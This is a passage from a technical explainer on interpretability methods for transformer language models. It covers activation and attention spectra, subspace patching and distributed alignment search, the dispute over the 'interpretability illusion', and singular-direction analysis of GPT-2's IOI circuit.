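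A researcher can leave out the first position, or standardise each column of the matrix so that all columns have the same variance. *Patterning* (2026) standardises a matrix of susceptibilities instead of activations. Susceptibilities measure how each head responds to small shifts in the training data. In the raw matrix, the second principal component only partly separated the induction heads and the earlier heads they work with from the other heads. With each head's column standardised, the second component separated them cleanly, and this held across random seeds.

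A drawback of standardising is that it makes a coordinate that barely varies count as much as one that varies a lot. Leaving the very large coordinates out of a plot makes the remaining directions easier to see, but those coordinates may be essential to the model. When Li fixed the three largest in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, the loss rose from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1. Fixing three random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18.

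### Variance and use

A simple example shows how far variance and use can come apart. Suppose a component writes an amount a along one direction and an amount b along another, and the later layers compute

logit difference = 0 × a + 30 × b

If a has a variance of 100 and b is either 0.1 or −0.1, the first direction accounts for 99.99% of the variance. But the later layers don't use it, and whether the logit difference is 3 or −3 depends only on b. The spectrum doesn't show this. Intervening on each direction separately would, because setting a to zero would leave the output unchanged and setting b to zero would reduce the logit difference to 0.

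The choice of prompts can also hide a direction completely. If every IOI prompt in the sample has the repeated name in first position, the S-inhibition heads' position signal is the same each time, and centring removes it. The spectrum then shows only the other variation in the heads' output, even though the position signal has a larger effect on the answer.

### Spectra during training

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, claims that a head's activation spectrum changes from one dominant direction to several as a capability emerges. The most detailed test used a transformer with 51 million parameters and 128 heads, trained from scratch on simple stories. Some training examples contained "The secret code is" followed by one of 512 codewords, and later asked for the code. At each checkpoint, Xu recorded every head's output at the position where the model has to answer, over 2,000 examples,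 and computed the singular values of each head's 2,000 by 32 matrix. Xu summarised these values with the entropy measure from the table above, though Xu calls it a participation ratio.

Xu doesn't mention centring in the procedure, and leaving it out makes sense here. A head that attends to the same default token in every example writes nearly the same vector, so its uncentred spectrum has one dominant direction and an effective rank near 1. Centring would remove this shared vector and leave only small variations, whose effective rank could be high or low. The "one dominant direction" in Xu's claim therefore mostly reflects the head's constant output rather than variation between examples.

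In the first training run, the effective rank of four heads in layer 0 rose from about 2 at step 400 to between 22 and 25 by step 1,000. One other head's rank changed by 12, and the rest changed by less than 10. By step 4,000, the four heads gave the codeword an average attention weight of 0.14 to 0.27, compared with 0.06 or less for the other heads in their layer. This fits Xu's explanation that the heads' output began to vary with the codeword once they attended to it. Xu then tested the four heads by setting their output to zero at step 4,000.

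| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on the codeword | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The four selected heads | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

The comparison with four other heads is good evidence that the spectrum picked out heads that matter for this task in particular. The two sets had about the same effect on ordinary text, but only the selected set affected the codeword. It's less clear whether the spectra changed before the model learned the task or at the same time, because the paper gives the accuracy at step 800 as 0.5 in one place and 0.98 in another.

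Xu repeated the training with five other random seeds and selected a different set of heads from the spectra each time. In two of these runs, the selected heads changed by only 9 to 11. Xu gives 14 as the upper limit on the change in unselected heads across all runs, so no single cutoff would have worked for every seed. In one of these two runs, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the four layer-0 heads selected in the first run, which were not selected in this one, lowered it to 0.251. The method therefore missed heads that were at least as important as those it found.

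A high effective rank isn't always a result of learning, either. In Pythia models, heads in layer 0 start at about 60, because an untrained head spreads its attention over many tokens and so mixes different content in each example. They fall to between 2 and 30 by the end of training. Xu therefore ranked heads in larger models by a sum over checkpoints, which rewards an effective rank that stays high:

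score = Σ (effective rank − 1) × (increase in the logarithm of training tokens)

In Pythia-410m, removing the six heads with the highest scores lowered accuracy on an induction task from 3.7% to 2.1%. Removing 11 heads that Xu chose by their attention pattern lowered it to zero. Only three of the 11 were among the top 30 by score, so someone using the spectra alone would have missed most of them.

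Xu's follow-up, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), examines three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which routes each token through a subset of its MLP weights. The clearest case is head 4.4 in Pythia 1B. The last column shows how strongly the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, relative to uniform attention.

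| Training tokens (billions) | Effective rank | Attention to the induction target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The effective rank first rose after about a twelfth as many tokens as the induction pattern took to appear. But it then fell by half before rising again, so the first rise may have reflected something other than induction. Xu reports that the effective rank was elevated when or before the pattern appeared in all ten induction heads examined. At least one head in OLMoE already had the pattern at the first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so the data can't show which came first there. Each model was also trained only once, and few checkpoints are available around the time the pattern forms.

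You can't tell from an early rise what a head will end up doing. Heads that attend mainly to the first token, and general-purpose heads in the first two layers, often had higher scores than the induction heads. Induction heads can also lose their role during training. The two strongest in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens had lost the induction pattern almost entirely by the end. Xu found that the effective rank of such heads fell as the pattern faded.

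Xu also compared activation spectra with weight spectra. Across 640 heads, the effective rank of a head's activations correlated weakly with the stable rank of its output matrix (0.32). In Pythia, the largest singular value of that matrix tended to be smaller in heads with higher effective rank (−0.55). Xu attributes this to heads that write through one dominant direction producing less varied output. However, the recipe records activations before the output matrix acts on them, so the matrix can't directly make them less varied. It is more likely that training shapes the two together. Neither weight measure predicted well which heads did induction.

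In a third paper, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), Xu found that heads can have a high effective rank without contributing to the model's predictions. After about a billion training tokens, the heads that would become Pythia 1B's previous token heads had an average effective rank of 32 and already attended strongly to the preceding token. Yet setting them to zero lowered the loss by more than removing random heads did, and accuracy did not fall relative to those controls. There were only five random control sets, and the heads may have been doing something the test didn't measure. Still, the result is a clear reason not to treat a rise in effective rank as evidence that a circuit has started to work.

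### Attention matrices and non-normality

The attention weights of a head on one prompt also form a matrix, A, with one row for each attending position. The entries above the diagonal are zero because tokens can't attend to later ones. A is therefore triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are each token's attention weight on itself. The first is always 1 because the first token can attend only to itself.

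Suppose each layer only replaced every token's vector with an average weighted by A. After enough layers, every position would normally hold the first token's content. The eigenvalues of A seem to give a simple estimate of how fast the differences between tokens disappear. If the second-largest eigenvalue is 0.1, we might expect each layer to reduce the differences to a tenth.

This reasoning works for normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are at right angles. Each component of a vector then shrinks separately, at a rate set by its own eigenvalue. Attention matrices are usually non-normal. Their eigenvectors are not at right angles, so a small vector can be the sum of large components that nearly cancel. If these components shrink at different rates, they stop cancelling, and the vector can persist or even grow for a while before it decays. Eigenvalues give the long-run rate of decay, which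 may not describe what happens over a transformer's few dozen layers.

A previous token head shows the problem in its simplest form. With three tokens, its attention matrix is

A = [[1, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]]

The eigenvalues are 1, 0 and 0, but differences between tokens can take more than one step to disappear. If the tokens start with values (0, 1, 0), the first step gives (0, 0, 1) and the second gives (0, 0, 0). The head copies the second token's value unchanged to the third token, and the next step discards it. In a prompt of 128 tokens, a value could last 126 steps in this way, even though every eigenvalue after the first is zero.

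Li tested the eigenvalue estimate on texts of 128 tokens in three models. For each layer, Li averaged the attention matrices of all heads and subtracted the part that copies the first token to every position. Multiplying the resulting matrices across layers shows how much of the difference between tokens can survive. The eigenvalue estimate instead multiplies the largest remaining eigenvalue of each layer. For comparison, Li shuffled the weights within each row of the attention matrices, which keeps attention equally concentrated but destroys the learned pattern.

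| Model | Measured survival | Eigenvalue prediction | Measured ÷ predicted | Same ratio after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410m, 24 layers | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3-8B, 32 layers | 9.7 × 10⁻²² | 7.5 × 10⁻³³ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The eigenvalue prediction was too low by about seven to eleven orders of magnitude. Contrary to the abstract, this error is absent in the shuffled matrices only for GPT-2. The prediction for the shuffled matrices was too high by about three orders of magnitude in Pythia and seven in Llama. The comparison shows that learned attention patterns make differences last longer than predicted from the eigenvalues, but not that eigenvalue predictions are reliable when there is no learned pattern.

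The error matters less for an actual transformer than it appears from these numbers. Each head adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there, but the calculation omits this, as well as OV matrices and MLP layers. When Li gave each token's existing content and the attention average equal weight, the measured survival in GPT-2 was 0.41. The eigenvalue prediction was still too low by a factor of about 300, but the differences between tokens no longer nearly vanished.

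Li also studied individual heads using the Kreiss constant, which gives a lower bound on how large differences can become if the same attention matrix is applied repeatedly. The constant is 1 for a normal matrix whose eigenvalues have absolute values of at most 1. Most heads had lower constants than their shuffled versions, including 125 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 and 1,021 of the 1,024 in Llama. These were mainly heads that attend to the first token. Attending to the first token removes differences between positions because every position receives the same content.

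Previous token heads tended to have higher constants relative to their shuffled versions, but not all of them did. Head 4.11, which belongs to the IOI circuit, had a constant of 9.6, compared with 9.1 after shuffling, so its high value comes almost entirely from concentrating attention on one token, regardless of which token it is. In heads 1.10 and 11.8, differences grew to nearly 16 times their starting size after 19 and 64 applications, which never happened in the shuffled matrices. However, a model applies each head only once per forward pass, so this growth doesn't happen in a normal run.

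Attention spectra also change with the prompt. On ordinary text, GPT-2's induction heads attended mostly to the first token and had constants between 1.0 and 1.6. On repeated random tokens, the heads began to attend to earlier matches, and their constants rose to between 2.0 and 2.8.

### Clamping the largest coordinates

To find out what causes heads to attend to the first token, Li clamped the three largest coordinates of the residual stream to zero, or to their median for that layer, before and after every layer. Li then measured the attention patterns on eight sequences.

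| Model | Attention to the first token, before → after | Kreiss constant, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 → 0.550 | 1.94 → 2.40 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 1.63 → 1.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 1.41 → 7.44 |

In Llama, attention to the first token nearly disappeared, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. The Kreiss constant rose to about the level of the shuffled matrices. Clamping three random coordinates had no visible effect. This is good evidence that the large coordinates cause Llama's heads to attend to the first token, and that this attention suppresses differences between tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the first-token pattern remained, so it must depend on something else.

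The random coordinates are a weak control because they are thousands of times smaller than the ones Li clamped. Removing very large coordinates also makes the layer normalisation scale up everything else at that position, so some of the effect may come from this rescaling rather than from what the three coordinates encode. Li attributes the contrast between the models to their normalisation and position encoding, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

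Finally, Li tested whether spectral measures could predict how much ablating a head affects a model. The measures included eigenvalues, Kreiss constants and related measures, and features of both attention and weight matrices. None of them, alone or combined, predicted the effect in any of the three models. Li concludes that a head's importance probably depends on how it is connected to other components.

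## Patching a single direction or subspace

Li's spectral measures didn't predict how much a head matters, but a decomposition also provides a list of directions, and a researcher can patch each one separately to see which ones the model uses.

### The formula

Suppose x clean and x corrupted are the activations of one component in the two runs. The researcher chooses some directions and makes them the columns of a matrix V. Each column must have length 1 and be orthogonal to the others. The patched activation is then

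x patched = x corrupted + VVᵀ(x clean − x corrupted)

Vᵀ measures the difference between the two runs along each chosen direction, and V turns these measurements back into a vector. The patched activation has its clean value inside the subspace that the directions span and its corrupted value everywhere outside it. If V contains a full set of directions, VVᵀ is the identity and the formula gives ordinary activation patching. For a single direction v, it becomes

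x patched = x corrupted + [v · (x clean − x corrupted)] v

Subtracting VVᵀx from an activation x instead deletes the subspace, which is how one study removed a two-dimensional induction subspace.

Singular directions and principal directions already meet the requirements for V. A researcher who uses eigenvectors has to orthogonalise them first.

### Three sources of directions

The singular directions of a weight matrix don't depend on any prompt or on the effect of the patch. For a head's output, a researcher can use the output directions of its OV matrix, which are the only ones the head can write to. One signal found this way is the inhibition channel in GPT-2. However, a feature may be spread over several singular directions or share one with other features.

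A few principal components of the activations may capture most of the difference between two runs, but they can miss a direction that varies little yet still determines the answer.

The third option is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains V so that the patch has the intended effect. The researcher specifies what the model should answer if one variable, such as the position of a name, took its value from the other prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts V to make this answer more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. Mueller and colleagues train only the k columns they need instead of a full rotation of the space. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the intended answer.

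*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments with variables for whether two inputs are equal and whether one word entails another. However, the entailment representation turned out to be made up of representations of the individual words. In basic DAS, the researcher chooses the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number by training a mask with values between 0 and 1.

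### How a patch can work for the wrong reason

DAS may find a direction that changes the output when patched, even though the component normally plays no part in the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) using an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, and for simplicity the output equals it.

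| Run | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Patch the whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Patch along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The difference between the two runs is (2, 0). Its component along (1, 1)/√2 is √2, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The two runs differ only in the first coordinate, which nothing reads, but the patch writes half of that difference into the second coordinate, which the output depends on. For a direction at an angle α to the first axis, the share transferred is cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant.

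No prompt produces the activation (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows with a simple case that such unnatural states can arise without any training. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions in activation space have no effect on the MLP's output.

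### Experiments on IOI and factual recall

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small by training one direction in the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Both lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the first two names. A patch that transfers the position signal should therefore make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

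They tested the directions on names and sentence templates that they hadn't used for training. In the table, a reduction of 100% brings the logit difference to zero, and a larger reduction means the patched model gives "John" the higher logit on average. The "readable part" of the MLP direction excludes the component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it excludes the component that the query matrices of the three name movers map to zero.

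| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Runs that answered "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the two-coordinate example. Patching it nearly halves the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP activation slightly increases the logit difference, and removing the unreadable part of the direction eliminates most of the effect. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose output along this direction differed between the two name orders, as we would expect if the direction carries their position signal.

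The most convincing test used an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in its activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching the original MLP direction did. A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so the effect must come from the MLP's place between the heads that write the position signal and those that read it.

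Using more dimensions didn't solve the problem. Patching a trained 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%. When Makelov and colleagues split each direction into its readable and unreadable parts and patched both separately, the reduction was only 17%. The same procedure did not reduce the effect of a 100-dimensional residual stream subspace, which was 190% before and 200% after.

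The factual recall experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, with a separate direction trained for each pair. Patching these directions in the MLP often changed the answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching the whole MLP activation, or only the readable part of each direction, had little effect.

The result also matters for ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated these edits in layers 20 to 35 with a one-dimensional intervention on activations. When they removed the unreadable part of the direction, the new answer gained less than 0.1% of the probability it could have gained. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the fact.

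### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as discoveries about how networks represent information across many neurons. They argue mainly that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a correct direction can have a part that this layer ignores. Removing that part could make a correct patch fail.

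They demonstrate this on a small network from the original paper. For an input x, the network's hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The third coordinate clearly carries the signal. If the input is 1 and a patch replaces the third coordinate with its value for an input of 5, the output becomes 5. Wu and colleagues split the direction (0, 0, 1) into an unreadable part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a readable part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the readable part alone raised the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change.

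But this result depends on leaving the readable part at its original length of about 0.45. The subspace formula requires a length of 1, which makes the patched output 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues report that the original code does rescale the parts. They say this would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes the illusion.

The test still doesn't work well here. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that is supposed to be illusory, also gives 5, and so does its readable part after rescaling. Neither the readable part nor the whole-activation patch distinguishes the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a transformer, where a similar rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

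Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the answer in only 4.2% of runs. The patch still had a large effect for one component at one position. The IOI model's average logit difference on the test prompts was about 3.3, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds from roughly 27 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. A fractional reduction can be misleading when the model is undecided. For example, if the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction barely changes.

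Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only insert the desired answer. The experiment shows that a working direction is easy to find, but can't establish that the direction represents a type of fact. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested on new names and templates.

Wu and colleagues' IOI results agree with the original ones. Their trained directions had an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% in the MLP activations. When they trained a direction on each layer 8 head separately, the accuracy was 0% for every head. Leaving head 8.6 or 8.10 out of the full set lowered accuracy most, but those two heads alone reached less than 20%. The position signal therefore seems to be spread over several heads, and a search through single heads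 would have missed it.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements but still disagree about whether two directions whose effects always cancel should count as part of a mechanism. In the two-coordinate example, it is mathematically valid to say that one direction raises the output by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a useful description of real MLP layers, and the random-weight test supports them, since the same description would apply to an MLP that had learned nothing. Patching along such a direction can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour, but it is poor evidence about where the model normally computes that behaviour.

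### Why a direction can exceed the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account. Let Δ be the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference at the midpoint between them. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects are

single direction v: (v · w)(v · Δ)
whole activation: w · Δ

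For any complete set of orthogonal directions, the single effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others have a negative total. The effects that single directions can have range between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ), which are

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|) and ½(w · Δ − |w||Δ|)

In the two-coordinate example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1), so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The eigenvectors are the two diagonal directions in the table. A method that maximises the effect will select the direction with eigenvalue 1, even though patching the whole activation has no effect.

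How much the effect of patching one direction can exceed that of patching the whole activation depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. When all prompt pairs share one gradient direction, θ is the angle between that direction and the pairs' average difference, and the largest possible ratio of the two effects is ½(1 + 1/cos θ). In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the last layer was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

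Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They patched the final residual stream at the last token, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as changing the entire prompt. Patching the direction found by DAS had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the prompt, the median deviation from that effect was only 3.0%. The training objective therefore accounts for most of the excess.

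The comparison can be even more misleading earlier in the network, where a trained direction can have a larger effect than the whole patch. On a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole residual stream at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the prompt, while patching a trained direction there produced 86%. Across six small models, DAS significantly exceeded the whole patch at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Holding all later attention patterns fixed removed 58% of DAS's total excess over the whole patch but only 10% of the total effect of whole patches, so trained directions often seem to work by changing where later heads attend.

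These experiments were all on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS, so choosing that location doesn't by itself prevent misleading results. Even their successful residual stream direction had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). That direction probably does carry the position signal, but its larger effect shouldn't count as evidence that it isolates the signal more cleanly.

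### Controls for subspace patches

The simplest control is to patch the whole component on the same prompts. If that has no effect but patching a direction within the component does, the direction may rely on a difference that the model normally ignores. This isn't conclusive, because the prompts could also differ in a second feature that counteracts the first. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for this in subject–verb agreement using prompt pairs that differed only in the subject's number. DAS still had a larger effect than patching the whole component in all 84 combinations of model and task.

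Patching only the readable part is a useful second check for MLP activations, because the output matrix determines exactly which directions have no effect. The check is harder to apply to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 of GPT-2 small that all later components ignore, so they had to use the name movers' queries as a substitute.

Researchers can also patch random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as a control. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, a random subspace with k of d dimensions has, on average, k/d of the effect of the whole activation. For 70 of 4,096 dimensions, that is only 1.7%, which is easy to exceed. A subspace fitted to another task is a better control because it contains directions in which activations actually vary. Comparisons with random subspaces would not detect the illusion, since a trained direction that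 uses a dormant pathway would also have a larger effect than they do.

Another option is to choose the subspace without optimising for the effect of the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose activations are as independent of each other as possible. The paper argues that this avoids the illusion, and the two-coordinate example supports the argument. Natural activations there are either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so their component along one diagonal determines their component along the other. A method that seeks independent subspaces would therefore not separate the two diagonals.

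### A subspace for tasks learned in context

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these controls to Llama-3-8B. Each clean prompt contained 12 examples of one relation, such as country and capital, followed by a query. The corrupted prompts broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers, but kept the format and length.

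They first patched the whole residual stream at the query token, one layer at a time. Recovery was near zero up to layer 14 and rose steeply after layer 21, so they chose layer 30 for the remaining tests. They then computed

C = HᵀY / n

where H contains the activations for n clean prompts and Y contains the corresponding targets. The singular values of C show how strongly each activation direction varies together with the targets. Tang and colleagues kept the smallest number of directions that accounted for 98% of the sum of squared singular values, which was 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. This is close to principal component analysis, but it selects directions by their relation to the task instead of by their variance alone.

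| Patch into the corrupted run | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Subspace with 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

The clean accuracy was 66.0%, so the subspace recovered 20.5 of 26 percentage points. In another test, Tang and colleagues patched in activations from a prompt with a different relation for the same entity. The model gave the answer for the new relation in 58.8% of cases with the chosen subspace, compared with 2.3% with a random subspace of equal dimension, 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task and 2.5% without a patch.

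This is good evidence that a small subspace carries most of what the whole patch restores. The directions weren't trained to maximise the effect of the patch, and they recovered less than the whole activation, so there is no sign of the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. But 78.8% is a share of the accuracy gap, not of the signal. The other 4,023 dimensions could have raised the right answer's logit without changing the accuracy.

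It's less clear whether the subspace represents the relation. Layer 30 is the second-last of the model's 32 layers, and by then the residual stream at the query token may largely encode the answer itself. Copying the directions for "Paris" would then restore the right answer even if the model had worked out the relation much earlier. Changing the relation doesn't rule this out, because the patched activation would also contain the new answer. A stronger test would patch in the subspace from a prompt with the same relation but a different query, and check whether the model applies the relation to the query in the patched prompt.

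Other studies found much larger subspaces. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a permutation test to choose 1,180 dimensions for Llama-3.1 70B. Patching more dimensions restored more of the model's performance, and consistently restored more than patching random subspaces of the same size. But the subspace matched less well across contexts at 2,048 dimensions, so the added directions may have carried prompt-specific information.

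*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search for the carry in addition problems at two stages of a model's training. The method selected 2,137 of 4,096 dimensions at one stage and 2,102 at the other, although a carry is a single yes-or-no variable. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about half of the squared difference between two activations. These counts are therefore at best loose upper limits on how many directions the model needs to represent the carry.

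## Decomposing the heads that patching has found

Tang and colleagues derived their subspace from activations. A researcher who has already traced a circuit can instead decompose the weights of its heads and test which singular directions carry the signal that patching detected. Most studies of this kind use the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where path patching has shown which heads affect which others.

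### Composition scores for single directions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, examined one known connection of each type of composition.

| Type | Writing head | Reading head | Components that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | S-inhibition heads | Name mover 9.9 | One per head |
| Value | Duplicate token head 3.0 | S-inhibition heads such as 7.9 | Two |
| Key | Previous token head 4.11 | Induction head 5.5 | None |

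They began with composition scores between whole heads, which use the weights to measure how strongly one head reads what another writes. The scores were of little use because heads that path patching had shown to be connected did not reliably score higher than random heads.

Merullo and colleagues then split the writing head's OV matrix into its 64 singular components and scored each one against the reading head. They number components from 0 in descending order of singular value, so 8.6.2 is the component of head 8.6 with the third-largest singular value.

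This helps in the earlier example of two heads that each have 64 equal gains and share one direction. The whole heads score only 1/64, or 0.016, but the shared component scores 0.125 on its own, and the other 63 score zero.

The real heads showed a similar contrast. Component 8.6.2 composed with name mover head 9.9 far more than the other components of head 8.6 did, scoring five standard deviations above the average. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component. In duplicate token head 3.0, two components (3.0.1 and 3.0.2) stood out. On long sequences of random tokens with some repeats, these two components separated the repeated tokens from the rest quite well.

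The method failed for key composition, possibly because a previous token head has to pass on which token came before. Distinguishing thousands of possible tokens takes many directions, while a signal for "first name" or "second name" needs only one.

### Removing and scaling the inhibition directions

To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score:

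inhibition score = attention of head 9.9 to "Mary" − its attention to the first "John"

If the head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention and "John" 0.1, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is about the average in the unedited model. One singular value of an S-inhibition head's OV matrix was then set to zero, and the edited model was run on IOI prompts.

Removing the component with the highest composition score lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. These drops are modest, but each edit changes only one head, and the other S-inhibition heads still supply the signal.

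A stronger test kept only one component in each S-inhibition head. Keeping the component with the highest composition score left an inhibition score of 0.3, close to half its original value, while keeping the one with the largest singular value left only 0.04. Both edits keep one direction per head, so the difference must come from which directions remain. The directions these heads write most strongly are evidently not the ones that matter for this task.

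A single component can write only along one line, so Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a chosen multiple of component 8.10.1's output direction. They varied the multiple on 200 IOI prompts, half with the right answer in first position and half with it in second.

Scaling the direction one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer. Random heads and unrelated components did not have the same effect. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the names in the prompt, so the direction must carry information about position. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads rely mainly on position.

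The duplicate token components gave a similar result one step earlier in the circuit. Merullo and colleagues added or removed these components' signal at one of the two names, just before the S-inhibition heads, and this also changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

Scaled vectors may be larger than anything the heads normally write, so patching with values from real prompts is a useful check. When Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition directions between minimally different IOI prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5%, which left the two names about equal on average. The model switched to the other name in 35% of cases, so the patch removed the original name's advantage more reliably than it reversed it.

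They compare these figures with the −8% and 0% that Makelov and colleagues got from patching the whole layer 8 MLP, which is too easy a comparison. A harder one is a direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised for the task, which gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The inhibition directions came close to this without any optimisation. Merullo and colleagues chose them because head 9.9 reads them, so the patch is less likely to have worked through the illusion described earlier.

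### Recalling an item from a list

On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists. For example, after "serotonin, dopamine, and" they attend to the items already named. Merullo and colleagues therefore suggested that the heads might help the model keep track of list items in general.

They tested this with a synthetic task. In each prompt, the first sentence lists N objects to buy, the second names all but one of them in a shuffled order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small's accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the model tended to predict the last item whether or not that was correct.

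Scaling a single inhibition direction could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object, but not to all of those in between. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three directions together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried all 9,261 combinations of 21 values per direction and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most for each combination.

The points formed a map of the list, with a region for each object. The regions for the middle objects were wedges between those for the first and last. With around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

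Merullo and colleagues then set the three directions to a point in the region for the right answer. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

This is good evidence that the three directions help determine which item the model retrieves. It isn't a practical fix, because the researcher has to know the position of the right answer to choose the point. The cause of the model's failures on long lists is less certain. The shrinking regions are consistent with a limit on how many positions the three directions can distinguish, but the model may also fail to compute the correct position.

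OPT and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also got worse as lists grew, though more slowly. Pythia 6.9B did well on lists of up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether these larger models use the same mechanism.

### How much of the circuit the weights reveal

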